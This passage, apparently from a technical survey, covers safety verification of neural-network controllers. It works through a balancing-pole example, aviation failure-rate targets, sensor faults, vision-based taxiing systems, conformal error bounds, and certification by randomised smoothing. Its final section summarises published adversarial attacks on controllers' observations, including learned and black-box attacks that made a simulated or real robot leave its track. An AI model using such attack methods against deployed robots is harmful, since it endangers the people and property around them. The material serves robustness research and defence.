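4. the possible disturbances form a compact set, and the distribution has full support on it, so that the disturbances close to any possible value always have a positive probability.

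Under these assumptions, the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set.

One half of the proof is immediate, because a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it.

For the other half, let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from state x, and suppose that V is positive somewhere. The assumptions guarantee that V has a largest value m on the safe set. From a state where V equals m, the probability of staying safe forever is the average of V over the possible next states, with V counted as zero outside the safe set. None of these values exceeds m, so they can average m only if the next state also has the value m with probability one. The same is true at every later step, so the system stays safe forever with probability one, and m must be 1.

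The last step shows that no possible disturbance can take the system out of the set of best states. If one did, all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, since f is continuous and the set is closed. Because of full support, these disturbances would together have a positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. The set of best states is therefore a robust invariant set. Wu and colleagues credit the part about probability one to Tkachev and Abate, and extend it to every possible disturbance.

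The pole satisfies the assumptions if a tilt of exactly 1 counts as safe, which makes no difference here. Some systems do not, such as a boat whose distance from a rock changes at each step by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −1 and 2 metres. On average the boat drifts away, and it has a good chance of never hitting the rock. But a long enough run of steps towards the rock would bring it there from any distance, so there is no robust invariant set. The theorem does not apply because the safe set, all the water on one side of the rock, is unbounded.

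Where the theorem does apply, the yes-or-no question is more basic than the word "inadequate" suggests. If the safe set contains no robust invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state, so no method of calculation can produce a positive lower bound. This also holds when the disturbance is an observation error, as in Zhi and colleagues' setting, provided that the error is bounded and the safe set is closed. They compute a lower bound on the probability over an infinite horizon first, and move to a finite horizon if that bound is below a preset threshold. For a loop like the pole at r = 0.51, the infinite-horizon bound must be zero, and only the finite-horizon bound can be informative.

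An infinite-horizon probability can also change as abruptly as a verdict. Tkachev and Abate show this with a system that stays safe for ever with probability one from some state. They change its noise so that at each step, with a small probability, the system jumps to a random state that may be unsafe. The best probability of staying safe for ever then drops from one to zero, however small the chance of a jump. For the pole at r = 0.49, a one-in-a-billion chance per step of a violent gust is enough to cause this drop. Over an hour, the same gust adds at most 0.0036 percent to the risk. The argument for replacing verdicts with probabilities therefore applies mainly to probabilities over a stated running time.

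### Starting outside the invariant set

When a robust invariant set does exist, infinite-horizon probabilities become useful for the states outside it, because these can have any value from 0 to 1. The pole shows this if its motor has limited strength. Suppose the motor can push with at most 0.75, which the controller already demands at a tilt of 0.5, and the draught is at most 0.2. For tilts to the right of 0.5 the loop becomes

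x′ = 2x − 0.75 + w

and for tilts to the left it is the mirror image. At a tilt of 0.55, the strongest draught to the right produces 0.55 again, so the interval [−0.55, 0.55] is a robust invariant set. At 0.95, even the most helpful draught leaves the tilt at 0.95, and from any larger tilt a fall is certain.

From a starting tilt between 0.55 and 0.95, whether the pole recovers depends on the draughts. At 0.75 the next tilt is 0.75 + w, so the pole is equally likely to move towards safety or away from it, and by symmetry it recovers with probability one half. Apart from the draught, the deviation from 0.75 doubles at each step, so the first few draughts largely decide the outcome. The pole recovers with probability 67/72, about 93 percent, from a tilt of 0.65, and with probability 5/72, about 7 percent, from 0.85. Every pole that recovers then stays safe for ever, but the correct verdict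 for all of these starting tilts is "unsafe".

In one of the examples that Wu and colleagues give, most of the safe set lies outside the invariant set. The state is a point (x, y) in a disc of radius 1, and its coordinates change according to

x′ = 0.5x + (0.4 + x² + y²)xd

and the corresponding equation for y, where d lies between −1 and 1. Without disturbance the point moves halfway to the centre at each step. The worst disturbance, d = 1, pushes it outwards unless x² + y² is at most 0.1, so the largest robust invariant set covers only a tenth of the disc. But the distribution of d is so concentrated around zero that its standard deviation is about 0.07, and values near 1 practically never occur. Wu and colleagues certified a positive lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ever over 86.9 percent of the disc. At the point (0.45, 0), outside the invariant set, the bound is 0.9409.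 They computed these bounds from sampled disturbances, so the bounds themselves hold with 99.9 percent confidence.

The bound is weaker for points from which the system takes more steps to reach the invariant set. In repeated runs of the same example, the region with a bound of at least 0.8 covered 43 percent of the disc on average. In all nine test systems, that region was larger than the one certified against every possible disturbance. In one of these systems, a model of two interacting species, three simulated runs began from the same state, and some stayed in the safe set while others left it.

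*A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024), an earlier work on computing such bounds, therefore presents a guaranteed probability of staying safe as a complement to robust invariance.

### The failure rates that aviation asks for

Whether a risk of 0.02 percent an hour is acceptable depends on what would happen if the system failed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began attaching numbers to such judgements in 1982. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on equipment for large aircraft, sorts failure conditions by severity and gives an acceptable average probability per flight hour for each class:

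- on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less for a major condition, such as a significant reduction in safety margins;
- on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less for a hazardous one, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people;
- on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less for a catastrophic one, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

At ten steps a second, 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. The machine that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ at each step therefore has 36,000 times the failure rate allowed for a function whose failure would be catastrophic. The pole in a draught of up to 0.51 has at least 68 times the allowed rate. In a draught of up to 0.501 it would meet the limit, although the correct verdict would still be "unsafe".

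The FAA's rate is an average over all aircraft of a type. To calculate it, engineers normally take the probability that the condition occurs on a flight of average length and divide it by that length. That probability covers a finite horizon, so aviation practice supports Zhi and colleagues on the kind of number engineers need.

The FAA generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient to show that a condition is improbable enough, because the assumptions and data behind the calculation are uncertain. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and tells designers to assume that single failures will occur, regardless of their probability. Its definition of an external event includes gusts, icing and lightning but excludes sabotage.

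A neural network controller does not fit neatly into this scheme. Suppose no part has broken and the network computes exactly what its trained parameters prescribe, but in a rare gust this is the wrong action. The FAA distinguishes failures, in which a component no longer functions as intended, from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. The network's wrong action looks more like an error. Failures and errors can both contribute to a catastrophic condition, but for errors in complex systems the circular recommends development assurance, a planned process of checking requirements and design that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse. The 10⁻⁹ figure therefore applies to the condition of the whole aircraft, and one cannot simply read it as the standard for a network's proven safety probability. The circular's definitions also do not settle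 whether a regulator would accept such a probability as evidence.

### When a yes is worth more than a probability

Defenders of yes-or-no verification can reply that most of these complaints concern the answer "unsafe". If the limit on the disturbance is trustworthy, a proof of safety is stronger than any probability below one, because it holds for any running time and any number of machines. By contrast, a fleet of 10,000 machines that each survive an hour with probability 0.9999 would average about one failure an hour.

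A proof of safety also holds regardless of how the disturbances are distributed or whether they are independent. The bound of 0.02 percent for the pole at r = 0.51 depends on both. It assumes a new, independent draught every tenth of a second, but real gusts last longer. In the extreme case, one draught is drawn from the same uniform distribution and blows steadily from then on. The pole then falls if the draught is stronger than 0.5, with a probability of 0.01/0.51, or about 2 percent. That is about 100 times the bound for independent draughts, although the range and distribution are the same. Yet the steady draught is safer in the long run, because in the other 98 percent of cases the pole never falls. At r = 0.49, the proof covers steady draughts, independent ones and everything in between.

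Wu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. For the model of two interacting species, they certify 93.7 percent of the safe set, compared with 79.8 percent under worst-case analysis, but they say that this means giving up a guarantee that holds with probability one for every disturbance in the assumed set.

The safe verdict is guaranteed only while draughts stay within the assumed limit of 0.49. If a draught exceeds that limit with probability q at each step, the proof still bounds the risk. The pole cannot fall before the first such draught, so the probability of a fall over T steps is at most Tq. This bound needs no probabilistic analysis of the loop, but it can be very loose. For Gaussian draughts with σ = 0.1, q is about 10⁻⁶, and the bound for an hour is about 3.4 percent. The direct calculation for the same draughts gave less than 2 × 10⁻¹³, because a single draught just over the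 limit is harmless unless several others push the same way.

To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour this way, an engineer would have to know that draughts exceed the limit less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, and no weather record is that long. An engineer who instead calculates the probability from a Gaussian or uniform distribution has the same problem, because the records are too short to check whether the distribution is accurate for such rare draughts.

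## Sensor noise and sensor faults

A draught moves the pole by the same amount whatever controller is installed, whereas a reading error reaches the plant only through the controller, which here multiplies it by 1.5. Without a draught, the loop is

x′ = 0.5x − 1.5δ

If the reading is off by at most d in either direction, the tilt stays below 3d, since 0.5 × 3d + 1.5d = 3d. The pole is therefore safe for any d up to one third.

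Another controller can suffer more from the same sensor. Suppose a more forceful one, u = −2.5(x + δ), takes over. The loop becomes

x′ = −0.5x − 2.5δ + w

The pole now swings to the other side at each step, but the tilt still halves. The forceful controller withstands draughts of up to 0.5, as the other one does, but it tolerates reading errors of only 0.2 instead of 0.33. In a neural network, the factor is the slope of the output, which varies from state to state, so the same reading error can be harmless in one position and dangerous in another.

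### Errors that last

Zhi and colleagues draw a new δ from the same distribution at every step, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. If δ is uniformly distributed between −0.35 and 0.35, the correct verdict is "unsafe", because 0.35 is more than a third. But the pole falls only after a long run of large errors in one direction, and the probability of such a run within an hour is below 2 percent, by the calculation used earlier for draughts. A sensor that is always wrong by 0.35 in the same direction, however, brings the pole down in five steps, or half a second.

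Sensor faults last in this way. Four common kinds affect the pole as follows.

| Fault | What the controller receives | What the pole does |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | the same value c at every step | its distance from a tilt of 1.5c doubles at each step |
| Biased | the true tilt plus a constant b | it settles at a tilt of −3b, or falls if b is more than a third |
| Drifting | the true tilt plus an error that keeps growing | it leans further and further; at 0.001 per step it falls after 34 seconds |
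| Missing | nothing | it depends on what the software uses instead |

Suppose the sensor freezes at 0 while the true tilt is 0.01. The controller receives a reading of an upright pole and does nothing, so the tilt doubles at every step and reaches 1.28, which is in the unsafe set, after seven steps. Freezing at the correct value of 0.01 would not help much. The controller would repeat a push that was right for only one step, and the pole would fall to the other side after eight steps.

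Missing readings cause the same failure if the software replaces them with zero or with the last value received. The software could instead predict the tilt from the plant's equations, but any error in the prediction also doubles at each step. If the pole starts upright and a steady draught of 0.01 goes unnoticed, the tilt after n steps is 0.01(2ⁿ − 1), which again passes 1 at the seventh step. A gap of two or three readings is harmless, because the controller can still correct the tilt when the readings return.

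### Adding the fault to the state

To calculate the risk from a fault, one adds the sensor's mode m to the pole's state x, so the state becomes a pair (x, m). The controller reads x + δ if the sensor is working and 0 if the sensor has frozen at zero. The mode follows a Markov chain, which means the probabilities of the next mode depend only on the current one. Some faults need another entry in the state, such as the value at which the sensor froze or the drift accumulated so far.

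We assume that a working sensor freezes at zero with probability 10⁻⁵ per step and never recovers. At ten steps a second, it lasts 2.8 hours on average, which is poor for a sensor. The probability that it keeps working for an hour, or 36,000 steps, is (1 − 10⁻⁵)³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.70. It therefore fails within the hour about 30 percent of the time, and in practice the pole falls after every failure because even the slightest tilt keeps doubling.

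Now add a monitor that recognises 99.9 percent of faults in time to stop the machine safely. From the working mode, the chain moves at each step to

- "working" with probability 1 − 10⁻⁵;
- "stopped safely" with probability 0.999 × 10⁻⁵;
- "frozen and unnoticed" with probability 0.001 × 10⁻⁵.

The probability of a fall within an hour drops from 30 percent to 0.03 percent. A yes-or-no verifier that includes the fault returns "unsafe" in both cases, because an unnoticed fault remains possible. This example supports Zhi and colleagues' argument more strongly than the noise they model. In their model, each error is independent of earlier ones, so the model would need an extension to represent a sensor that breaks.

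The 99.9 percent has to be the share of faults that the monitor catches within seven steps. If it were instead an independent chance of noticing the fault at each step, the probability of missing it seven times in a row would be 10⁻²¹, which is not believable. A fault that the monitor misses once probably has some property that makes the monitor miss it again, such as a bias small enough to look normal.

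Engineers often install three sensors and use the middle reading. If two sensors are wrong by at most d and the third is arbitrarily wrong, the middle reading is still wrong by at most d, because it equals one of the two good readings or lies between them. A yes-or-no verifier can then prove the pole safe against any single sensor fault, which is useful given the FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. But the proof does not show how often two sensors fail. With three of the poor sensors and no repairs, there is a 22 percent chance that at least two fail within an hour, even without a shared cause such as a power supply failure.

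### When the sensor is a neural network

Many machines use a second neural network to estimate their position from camera images. This network's errors depend on the scene, and successive images show almost the same scene, so an error on one image tends to be followed by an error on the next. The errors are therefore not independent noise, and they are not faults either.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to calculate a safety probability for such a system. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses one image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

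No verifier could follow every possible image through the camera and the network, so they replaced both with a table of error rates. They divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, and counted how often it reported each range for each true range. For the heading, this gave:

| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
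|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model randomly draws a reported distance and heading according to these rates, looks up the controller's action, and moves the aircraft. The model is a Markov chain with few states, and PRISM, a program that computes probabilities for such chains, analysed 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds.

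One can follow the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. With probability 0.27, the wrong readings make the controller turn it right. With probability 0.037, the next readings then make the controller turn it right again, past the 35-degree limit. The aircraft therefore has about a 1 percent chance of breaking the heading requirement within two steps.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that rejects an image if it produces a pattern of neuron values that often accompanies a large error. The guard rejected 17.9 percent of images. On the rest, the network reported the correct heading range 76 percent of the time, up from 70 percent. With the new error rates, the two-step risk falls to about 0.4 percent. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. In the model, rejections are independent,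 so the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, glare or whatever else spoilt the first image would probably still be there for the next nine.

The error rates are estimates from a finite set of images, so the researchers computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities. However, the calculation could not get beyond a horizon setting of 4 within two hours. The researchers also assumed that the images were representative and that conditions would not change.

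### Light and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that assumption matters. The researchers split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark groups. The network reported the correct heading for 91 percent of the bright images and 54 percent of the dark ones. They built a separate table of error rates for each group and calculated the probability of leaving the permitted range over two stretches of 20 steps. The calculation uses the worst starting distribution that gives the aircraft at least a 0.9 probability of being centred and straight.

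| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled model treats the lighting as changing at random with every image. Its estimate of 30.7 percent is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. A probability can therefore mislead as badly as a verdict if it averages over conditions that last. The remedy is to include the lighting in the model, as with the sensor's mode for the pole.

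Nobody knows in advance when the light will change, so Watson and colleagues also derived a bound for bright and dark stretches in any order. They look for a condition on the aircraft's position that, if it holds at the start of a stretch, limits the risk of failure during that stretch to ε. The condition must also hold at the end of the stretch if the aircraft has not failed. The risk over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright stretches alone they could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6 percent over ten stretches. For bright and dark stretches in any order they needed ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84 percent over five.

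In their second case study, which used a model racing car with a laser scanner, the risk depended on the shape of the track. It was 34 percent for four left turns in a row and 7 percent for four right turns. They warn against taking these figures too literally, because the models simplify the real systems considerably.

### Bounding the error over a whole run

Error rates for a handful of ranges describe a sensor only coarsely. Conformal prediction instead uses data to find a bound that the error will probably not exceed, which can then be given to an ordinary reachability tool. The method takes the largest perception error from each of N recorded runs of the system and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For a 95 percent guarantee, the bound is the error in position 0.95(N + 1), rounded up. With 99 runs, this is the 95th smallest.

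If every order of the recorded runs and the next run is equally likely, the next run's largest error stays within this bound with a probability of at least 95 percent. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method compares only whole runs. Bounding each of 90 time steps separately and adding up the risks would require a confidence of 1 − 0.05/90 at each step. This would take at least 1,799 runs, while the method based on whole runs needs only 19. More data improves the bounds from both methods.

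A single bound for the whole run has to cover the system's worst moments. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the states into regions and computes a bound for each. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions. The method divides the permitted 5 percent risk among the regions so that all the bounds hold together with 95 percent probability.

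Geng and colleagues tested this method on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must build up speed on one hill to get over another. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, and its errors varied strongly with the position. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using half to choose the regions and bounds and half for testing. With seven regions, the widths of the computed sets of possible states added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result from a method whose bounds vary with time. With two regions the total was 9.8, so the choice of regions matters. The seven-region analysis took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the other method, because a set of states that spans several regions has to be split and each part followed separately. On the test runs, the bounds held 95.2 percent of the time.

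The qualitative reachability tool in this method checks whether the system is safe, assuming that the errors stay within their bounds. Because the bounds hold with a probability of at least 95 percent, a "safe" verdict proves that the system stays safe over the horizon with at least that probability. An engineer can thus get a lower limit on the probability of safety without a quantitative verifier, but the data restrict how high that limit can be. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 10⁻⁹ per run would require about a billion recorded runs.

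### Assuming the worst reading at every moment

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the reading is wrong by at most a given amount, and that the error at each moment is the most harmful one possible within this limit. The verification itself does not use probability.

Their analysis works backwards from the unsafe set. With errors of up to 0.4, the pole can fall at the next step if 0.5|x| + 0.6 is at least 1, which is true for any tilt of 0.8 or more. The errors can produce a tilt of at least 0.8 from any tilt of 0.4 or more, and a tilt of at least 0.4 from any starting position. The worst errors can therefore bring the pole down within three steps, even from upright. With errors of up to 0.3, a fall at the next step would require a tilt of at least 1.1. The pole has already fallen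 at a tilt of 1, so these errors cannot bring it down from any smaller tilt, and the controller is safe.

Lin and colleagues do this in continuous time. For each state on a grid, they compute how close the worst errors could bring the system to the unsafe set. A positive distance means the state is safe. For a simple controller, they can find the worst error exactly. For a neural network, they use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network could give for all readings within the limit, then assume the worst command between those bounds. The network might never give that command, so the result is conservative.

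They applied the method to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position from images, and a simple formula converts the estimates into steering. They measured the network's errors on simulated images and set the error limit to cover a chosen share of them. The original controller was provably safe with limits that covered up to 99.68 percent of the observed errors. At 99.7 percent it was no longer safe, but other settings of the same formula were. A controller that reacted too strongly to the estimated distance from the line overcorrected and left the runway. One that reacted too strongly to the estimated heading drifted off while it appeared to be aligned.

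The figure of 99.68 percent is the share of test images on which the assumption held, not the probability that the aircraft stays safe. About one image in 310 breaks the assumption. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, the probability that all 200 images in a run satisfy the assumption would be about 53 percent. The aircraft would be safe more often than that, because one large error seldom causes an accident. But if large errors cluster, for example when the sun is low, most runs would have none and a few would have many. The analysis doesn't give the probability of a safe run in either case.

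The second system is a rover that drives at night and tracks its position with a camera. In the dark, the camera acts as a drifting sensor, with an error limit that grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each position, both with a controller that plans ahead and with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network had to turn on the lights slightly earlier, partly because it imitated the controller imperfectly and partly because its bounds were loose.

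They also simulated 10,000 runs from each state of the planning controller, with random errors. The simulations missed many states that the worst-case analysis correctly identified as unsafe. Random testing therefore cannot replace the proof, but the misses suggest that harmful sequences of errors are rare, as harmful sequences of draughts were for the pole at r = 0.51.

In a simplified test with one obstacle, the volume of states that the verification tool NNV marked as possibly unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the volume marked by the new method. NNV took about 15 minutes and the new method took under half a minute, though they ran on different hardware. The new method's advantage depends on having few state variables, because with 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and four need a hundred million.

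### When a bound on sensor error is credible

Lin and colleagues point out that one can always choose an error limit large enough to cover every error that occurs, but the result may be useless. For the pole, the frozen sensor's error is as large as the tilt itself, so a limit that covers it must be at least 1, and safety cannot be proved with any limit above a third.

A limit on sensor error is most credible when it follows from how the sensor works. An intact disc with 1,000 evenly spaced marks that reports the nearest one cannot be wrong by more than half the spacing between marks, or 0.18 degrees. For cameras, *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives limits for every pixel in a similar way. It builds the image from separate objects and calculates how each one's pixels can change as the system moves. The limits hold for every image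 that the scene model can produce, so they don't cover dirt on the lens unless the model includes it.

The largest error in a test is much weaker evidence. If someone had used the largest error among the 11,108 TaxiNet images as the limit, the error on each later image would have about a 1 in 11,109 chance of exceeding it, even if the later images came from the same distribution as the test images. At ten images a second, this would happen about three times an hour.

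Conformal bounds include this risk in their stated confidence, but only for runs with the same controller under the same conditions. Changing the controller changes which states the machine visits and therefore which images it receives. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check to use in new surroundings. The method replaces each error rate in a model like the taxiing one with an interval and computes the safety probability for the worst rates in those intervals. It then uses new data to estimate the probability that the true rates still lie inside them.

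For ordinary sensors, it often makes sense to treat noise and faults separately. While the pole's sensor works, a limit of 0.1 on its error may be easy to justify, and if it is, a qualitative proof is enough. The remaining risk is that the sensor breaks without anyone noticing. No analysis of the network can reduce that risk, and any estimate of it is only as accurate as the engineer's knowledge of the sensor's failure rate.

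## Deliberate attacks on what the controller sees

Unlike noise or a fault, an attacker chooses each error for the harm it will do. The attacker may also watch how the plant and controller respond and change tactics during the run. No single distribution of δ describes such errors, because each one can depend on the current state and on everything that happened before.

Suppose there is no draught and an attacker can shift each of the pole's readings by up to 0.34 in either direction. The loop is

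x′ = 0.5x − 1.5δ

Independent, uniformly distributed errors of this size have the same effect as draughts of up to 0.51, so they bring the pole down in less than 0.02 percent of one-hour runs. An attacker can instead report at every step that the pole is 0.34 further to the left than it is. The controller then pushes too far to the right, which has the same effect as a constant draught of 0.51 and brings the upright pole down in six steps, or 0.6 seconds.

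A budget of 0.32 is below the pole's limit of one third, so no attacker can make the pole fall, however much they know about the system.

The attack with 0.34 repeats the same error at every step, like a badly biased sensor. Against the more forceful controller, u = −2.5(x + δ), the attacker has to keep changing the error, because the pole swings to the other side at each step. With a budget of 0.25, a constant error never takes the tilt past 0.625, but reversing the error at every step, in time with the swing, brings the pole down in three steps.

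### The attacker as a second decision-maker

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modeled this situation as a state-adversarial Markov decision process in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. The state-adversarial version adds, for each state, a set of false readings that the attacker may substitute for the true one. The substitution does not change the plant's true state.

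If the controller is fixed, finding the best attack is itself an ordinary decision problem, in which the attacker's action is the false reading and the attacker gains whatever the controller loses. The lowest expected total reward from state s satisfies

V(s) = min over δ of E[r + γV(s′)]

where r is the reward for the step and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The expectation covers whatever is random in the plant and the controller. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the correct values.

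Finding the best controller is harder. Zhang and colleagues proved that, among controllers that react only to the current reading, sometimes none is best from every state. In their three-state example, the controller that is optimal without an attacker gets no reward under attack, while one that picks actions at random still gets some.

They also proved that an attacker can do little damage if small shifts in the reading barely change the controller's action probabilities. Their bound on the damage is too loose to be a practical guarantee. For γ = 0.99, it limits the loss to 19,802 times the largest one-step reward, multiplied by the largest change in the action probabilities. The total reward cannot exceed 100 times the largest one-step reward, so the bound is informative only if that change is below about 1 percent. But the bound gave them a reason to penalise such changes during training.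 On a simulated humanoid robot, the reward under the strongest of five attacks was 884 for an ordinary controller and 6,074 for one trained with the penalty.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), much the same team trained a second neural network to be the attacker. The training needs no access to the controller's parameters, because the attacking network only has to run the controller and see how much reward it collects. The researchers compared this attacker with uniform random errors of the same maximum size on four simulated robots, averaging the reward over 50 runs:

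| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random errors | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

The robot is rewarded for moving forwards, so a negative reward means that the attacker made it run the wrong way. For Ant, a test with random errors would have shown a loss of 7 percent.

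Such an attack can work without a neural network. The researchers also tested a policy stored as a plain table, for an agent walking on a small grid with traps. An attacker who could shift the agent's reported position by one square repeatedly made it walk into a trap. A policy that also used past readings almost eliminated the effect. Analyzing the network alone would miss this kind of weakness, because it comes from relying on a single reading.

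Later attacks are more efficient. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes a method that first finds the most harmful action and then calculates the false reading that would make the controller take it. This makes attacks on controllers with image inputs practical. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, includes attacks that force the controller to follow a policy chosen by the attacker.

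The drop in reward that a learned attacker causes is a lower bound on the worst possible drop. A stronger attacker may exist, so withstanding a learned attacker does not prove that a controller is robust.

### Attacking a robot without access to its controller

How much an attacker needs to know matters for whether these results apply outside the laboratory. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, assumed that the attacker has no access to the controller and only has recordings of the task being done safely, 20 runs in the simulated tests. From these recordings and some practice in a similar environment, the attacker trains

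- a model that predicts the next reading;
- a score for how unlike safe behaviour a predicted reading is;
- a stand-in for the unknown controller.

At each step, the attacker searches for the false reading that would make the stand-in do the most harm, as measured by the score, and sends that reading to the real controller.

They tried this on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. Its controller receives 130 numbers, 128 of which summarise the camera image. When the attacker could change each number by up to 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, typically after about 93 of 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all five runs with random errors of the same maximum size and in all 20 runs without interference. When the attacker could change each number by up to 0.2 and also use the real controller's gradients, which show how its output responds to each input, the robot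 left the track in all nine runs.

The number of inputs helps explain the gap. If a command depended equally on all 130 inputs, the worst combination of shifts would change it about 20 times as much as a typical random combination, because random shifts mostly cancel. An attacker therefore gains from coordinating the errors within each reading as well as over time.

In the robot experiment, Fan and colleagues altered the numbers that the software produced from the camera image, so an attacker would first have to break into the robot's perception software. They did not test attacks on the camera itself. In the simulations, the attack beat every other method with the same access in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, but did worse than random errors in the other three.

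Reward was a poor indicator of safety violations. In a driving simulator, the attack raised the average number of speeding steps per run from 0.01 to 11.93, while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. In one drone task, both reward and safety violations rose with the attack budget.

Training with random errors did not protect the controllers. The table gives the average safety cost per 300-step run at a budget of 0.1, where each step adds at most 1.

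| Training | Car on a circular course | Drone on a straight course |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 65.6 |
| With uniform random errors | 71.9 | 259.2 |
| With the best penalty on changed actions | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues introduced this kind of penalty. When there was no attack, it cut the drone controllers' reward to about half that of the ordinary controller. The zero for the drone also applies only to this attack.

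### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee against every attack within a budget. The controller adds random noise to each reading before using it, and the noise hides part of what the attacker does. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved such a guarantee for attackers who adapt during the run. They limit the attack over the whole run instead of at each step:

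√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ b

The attacker can spend this total budget b on a few critical moments or spread it out.

Suppose the controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and without an attack the run succeeds with probability p. Success can mean any yes-or-no outcome, such as never entering the unsafe set. The proof considers the worst possible dependence of success on the noise:

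1. For any attacker who makes random choices, some attacker without random choices does at least as much damage.
2. In the worst case over all systems, the most damaging attack spends the whole budget on one number in the first reading. This shifts the centre of one Gaussian from 0 to b.
3. The outcome most vulnerable to this shift is one where the run succeeds exactly when that noisy number is below some threshold. Since success has probability p without the shift, the threshold is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.
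4. After the shift, the number is below the threshold with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ), and no attacker can push the probability of success lower than this.

For p = 0.99, the guarantee is 91 percent if b equals σ, 63 percent if b is twice σ, and 25 percent if b is three times σ. The proof doesn't use the plant's equations or any details of the network, so it works for controllers too large for reachability analysis. For the same reason, the guarantee can be very pessimistic.

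In the pole example, with added noise of σ = 0.1 and no attack, the pole stays up for an hour with probability at least 0.9997. The formula then guarantees 93 percent against an attacker with a total budget of 0.2, and 6 percent against one with 0.5. But a direct calculation for the original controller, without added noise, shows that false readings with a total budget of b can tilt the pole by at most 1.5 · √(4/3) · b, or about 1.73b, so no attacker with a budget below 0.577 can make it fall.

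Covering a long attack also requires a large total budget. A shift of 0.34 at each of six steps uses 0.83, and the same shift at every step for an hour uses about 65. More noise permits a larger b but also disturbs the controller. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same trade-off. For larger budgets, it obtains tighter bounds on the average reward than Kumar and colleagues, but it finds that too much noise lowers the reward.

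*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) used smoothing to certify individual actions as well, by calculating how far a reading can shift before the controller chooses a different action. Such a certificate is stricter than safety requires. In the video game Pong, for instance, a wrong move while the ball is far away does not necessarily lose a point, but it breaks a guarantee that requires every action to stay the same.

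The guarantee applies only to the controller with the added noise. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that smoothing reduced the success rate to about 65 percent for every method tested, even without an attack. The researchers therefore recommend running the controller without smoothing, which gives up the guarantee, and treat the certificate as a check on how smoothly the controller responds.

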